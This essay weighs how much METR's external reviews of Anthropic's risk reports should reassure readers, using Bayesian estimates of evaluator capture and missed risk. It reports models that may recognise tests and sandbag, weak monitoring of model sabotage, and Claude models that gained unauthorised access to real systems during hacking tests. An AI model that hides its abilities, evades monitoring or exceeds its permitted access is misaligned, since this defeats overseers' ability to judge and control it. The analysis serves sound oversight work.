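METR described the review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal report. The report was enough to judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, because it contained the whole argument, but it was much less suitable for judging the models themselves. In March, when METR (2026) reviewed a report on sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, it had Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions and drew on its own tests of the model.

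Even direct tests might not have settled the matter. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports that Anthropic admitted models may recognise tests more often than researchers think. Models could also "sandbag", or do badly on purpose. Sandbagging is a particular problem for METR's reassurance, because a model that hid its abilities would look harmless.

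There is better evidence that the models' capabilities were limited. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk from the July models was low, though it said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR spent about 11 weeks on internal data and also interviewed employees. METR concluded that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. This review covered a different danger, and METR did both reviews, so any capture could have affected both, but METR had seen far more for this one.

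Reassurance based on limited capability also goes out of date fastest. In the same assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it saw no convincing evidence that this improvement would slow substantially within 12 months. METR had already published an evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September. A hospital manager choosing a model in December therefore shouldn't apply the October verdict to the models Anthropic sells by then. The verdict also concerned catastrophes, so the manager can't use it to judge whether a model gives sound medical advice.

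### Who could reward or punish METR

Anthropic had the most influence because it could veto the review, limit METR's future access or stop inviting it. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic had promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive outside reviews of its risk reports, so it had no firm duty to commission another.

The timing gave METR more to lose. Anthropic announced METR's new access terms five days before the review, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported. METR might not have wanted to embarrass a company that had just granted it those terms. The new terms didn't cover the October review, but they made it harder for Anthropic to use its veto, because it had just publicly given up that veto for METR's later work.

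METR's donors and other safety researchers can also reward or punish it. Many would probably forgive a harsh review of Anthropic more readily than a careless assurance that its models were safe. METR therefore had some reason to criticise the report, though none of these people could stop publication.

Anthropic would have wanted METR to agree that the risk was low, though it would probably have preferred a reason that gave its safeguards more credit. The criticism of the report clearly went against Anthropic's interest. METR's doubts about its own methods went against METR's interest, because they make its reviews look less useful.

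Criticism that only repeats limitations a developer has already admitted does the developer little harm, so it is weak evidence of the critic's independence. Anthropic's report already lists several limitations, including that models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes and that their behaviour might change suddenly as they grow. METR went further by calling the report "far from adequate", though it accepted Anthropic's rating, as it had in May.

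### What was missing from the public documents

Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's October review. METR made minor changes to wording and methodology after feedback from Anthropic, and said its conclusions stayed the same. But, as with the May review, readers had less evidence than METR, because Anthropic had already left the monitoring examples out of its own public report.

METR did tell readers that the missing examples made the monitoring look worse, but readers don't know how much worse. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details, since they might help someone get around the monitoring.

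For the November assessment, METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their own research. The October review may have needed no redactions partly because METR had seen less.

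### Evaluators who depend on someone else

The UK AI Security Institute relies on Anthropic for access but not for money. It publicly reported an incident involving Mythos 5 during its hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) mentions this incident but mainly covers four others, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. An outside partner had built the tests, and Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access.

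Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three of these incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which led them to the fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Its first account was incomplete, and preparing evidence for an outside evaluator helped correct it.

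Commentators without special access can't test unreleased models, but they don't have to worry about losing access. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter for chemical and biological risks. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses, among other problems, a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. These disclosures support METR's doubts about safeguards, and readers can check them without trusting METR. But the disclosures came from Anthropic, so they can't show what it has failed to notice or chosen not to report.

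The most alarming expert view comes from Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) warned that out-of-control AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. He doesn't need access from Anthropic, but METR began at his research centre, so he may share its outlook. He was talking about future systems, so his warning is compatible with METR's view that the July models posed a low risk because they weren't yet capable enough.

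The most helpful evaluator would have separate funding, full access to the July models and the right to publish, but nobody in this group had all three. thezvi reports that the trust that helps govern Anthropic could have requested an outside review but had not. Anthropic's report does include a review of the section by Claude, but Claude is not an independent evaluator.

### How far each finding should move a reader

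Here c is the probability that METR would have agreed with "low" whatever it had found. For someone who started at 0.3, METR's criticism of Anthropic in May lowered c to between 0.13 and 0.26, depending on how often captured evaluators publish mild criticism. The November assessment might lower it a little more, since METR said Anthropic's public report "overall understates" how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated. But Anthropic may have welcomed that criticism, because it was about to sell shares to the public and investors may have been pleased to hear that its research was speeding up. A range of 0.1 to 0.3 for c seems reasonable.

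The earlier calculations assumed that an independent evaluator wrongly calls a dangerous system safe only 10% of the time. That is too generous here, because METR itself doubted that it would have detected a higher risk. If m is the chance that an independent METR would miss one, the likelihood ratio of its reassurance is:

(c + 0.9(1 − c)) / (c + m(1 − c))

The table gives this ratio and, in brackets, the probability that the risk was low for a reader who started at even odds.

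| Chance of missing a higher risk (m) | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8 (83%) | 2.5 (72%) |
| 30% | 2.5 (71%) | 1.8 (65%) |
| 50% | 1.7 (62%) | 1.4 (59%) |

Nobody has measured m, but 30–50% fits METR's description of a lightweight review better than 10% does. The reassurance should then raise the reader's estimate from 50% to between 59% and 71%. Proof that METR was completely independent would raise it only to 64–75%. The thin evidence therefore weakens the verdict more than the risk of capture does, although critics have mostly argued about capture.

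METR's criticism of Anthropic's report deserves more weight. Suppose that the reader starts at even odds that the report's evidence was inadequate, and that an independent METR would judge this correctly 90% of the time. Suppose also that a captured METR would publish such criticism half the time, whatever the truth. If the probability of capture, c, is 0.1, the likelihood ratio is 6.1 and the reader should be 86% confident that the evidence was inadequate. If c is 0.3, the ratio is 3.5 and the reader should be 78% confident.

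The same people wrote both findings, but they had better evidence for the criticism and less to gain from it. The two findings are also compatible, as they were in May. METR's finding about monitoring deserves a weight somewhere between the two. It went against Anthropic's interest, but METR had seen only examples, which can't show how often the monitoring fails.

A reader who suspects METR of exaggerating danger would do the calculation the other way round. If a captured METR would always criticise, the ratio for its criticism falls to between 2.5 and 4.8, while the ratio for its agreement that the risk was low keeps its full value of 1.8 to 3.0. For this reader, the criticism and the agreement deserve more similar weight.

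### A trusting reader and a suspicious reader

A trusting reader might start 80% sure that the risk was low, perhaps because Anthropic's models had caused no catastrophe despite heavy use. This reader sees METR's published criticisms as good evidence of independence and sets c at 0.1 and m at 30%. After METR's verdict, they are 91% sure.

A suspicious reader starts at 50% and sets both c and m at 50%. They might agree with Gyges that METR, with roughly 35 employees, is too small for the job. Gyges also says that $10 million of METR's recent funding came from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges admits having no proof that anyone meant the money for METR from the start. For this reader, METR's verdict has a ratio of only 1.3, which raises their estimate to 56%.

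The suspicious reader could even finish below 50%. If they had been relying on Anthropic's safeguards, learning that its monitoring was weaker than it seemed should worry them, and they may not trust METR's judgement that the risk was still low. But the drop would come from the evidence about monitoring, not from their suspicion of METR.

Most of the gap between the two readers comes from their starting odds. The trusting reader's final odds are nearly eight times the suspicious reader's. Their starting odds account for a factor of four, and their different views of METR for a factor of about two.

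It would be most useful for both to know whether Mythos 5 or Model 2 could have secretly caused a catastrophe if it had tried. METR's reassurance depends mainly on the answer being no. An evaluator with full access could register its plan in advance and then test this without Anthropic's money or the risk of a veto.

Suppose both readers accept that this evaluator is independent and right 90% of the time. If it also found that the risk was low, the trusting reader would be 99% sure that the risk was low, and the suspicious reader 92%. If it found a higher risk, their confidence would fall to 52% and 12%. They would still disagree, but neither would have much reason to rely on Anthropic's rating. Both should adjust less if the models might have recognised the test.
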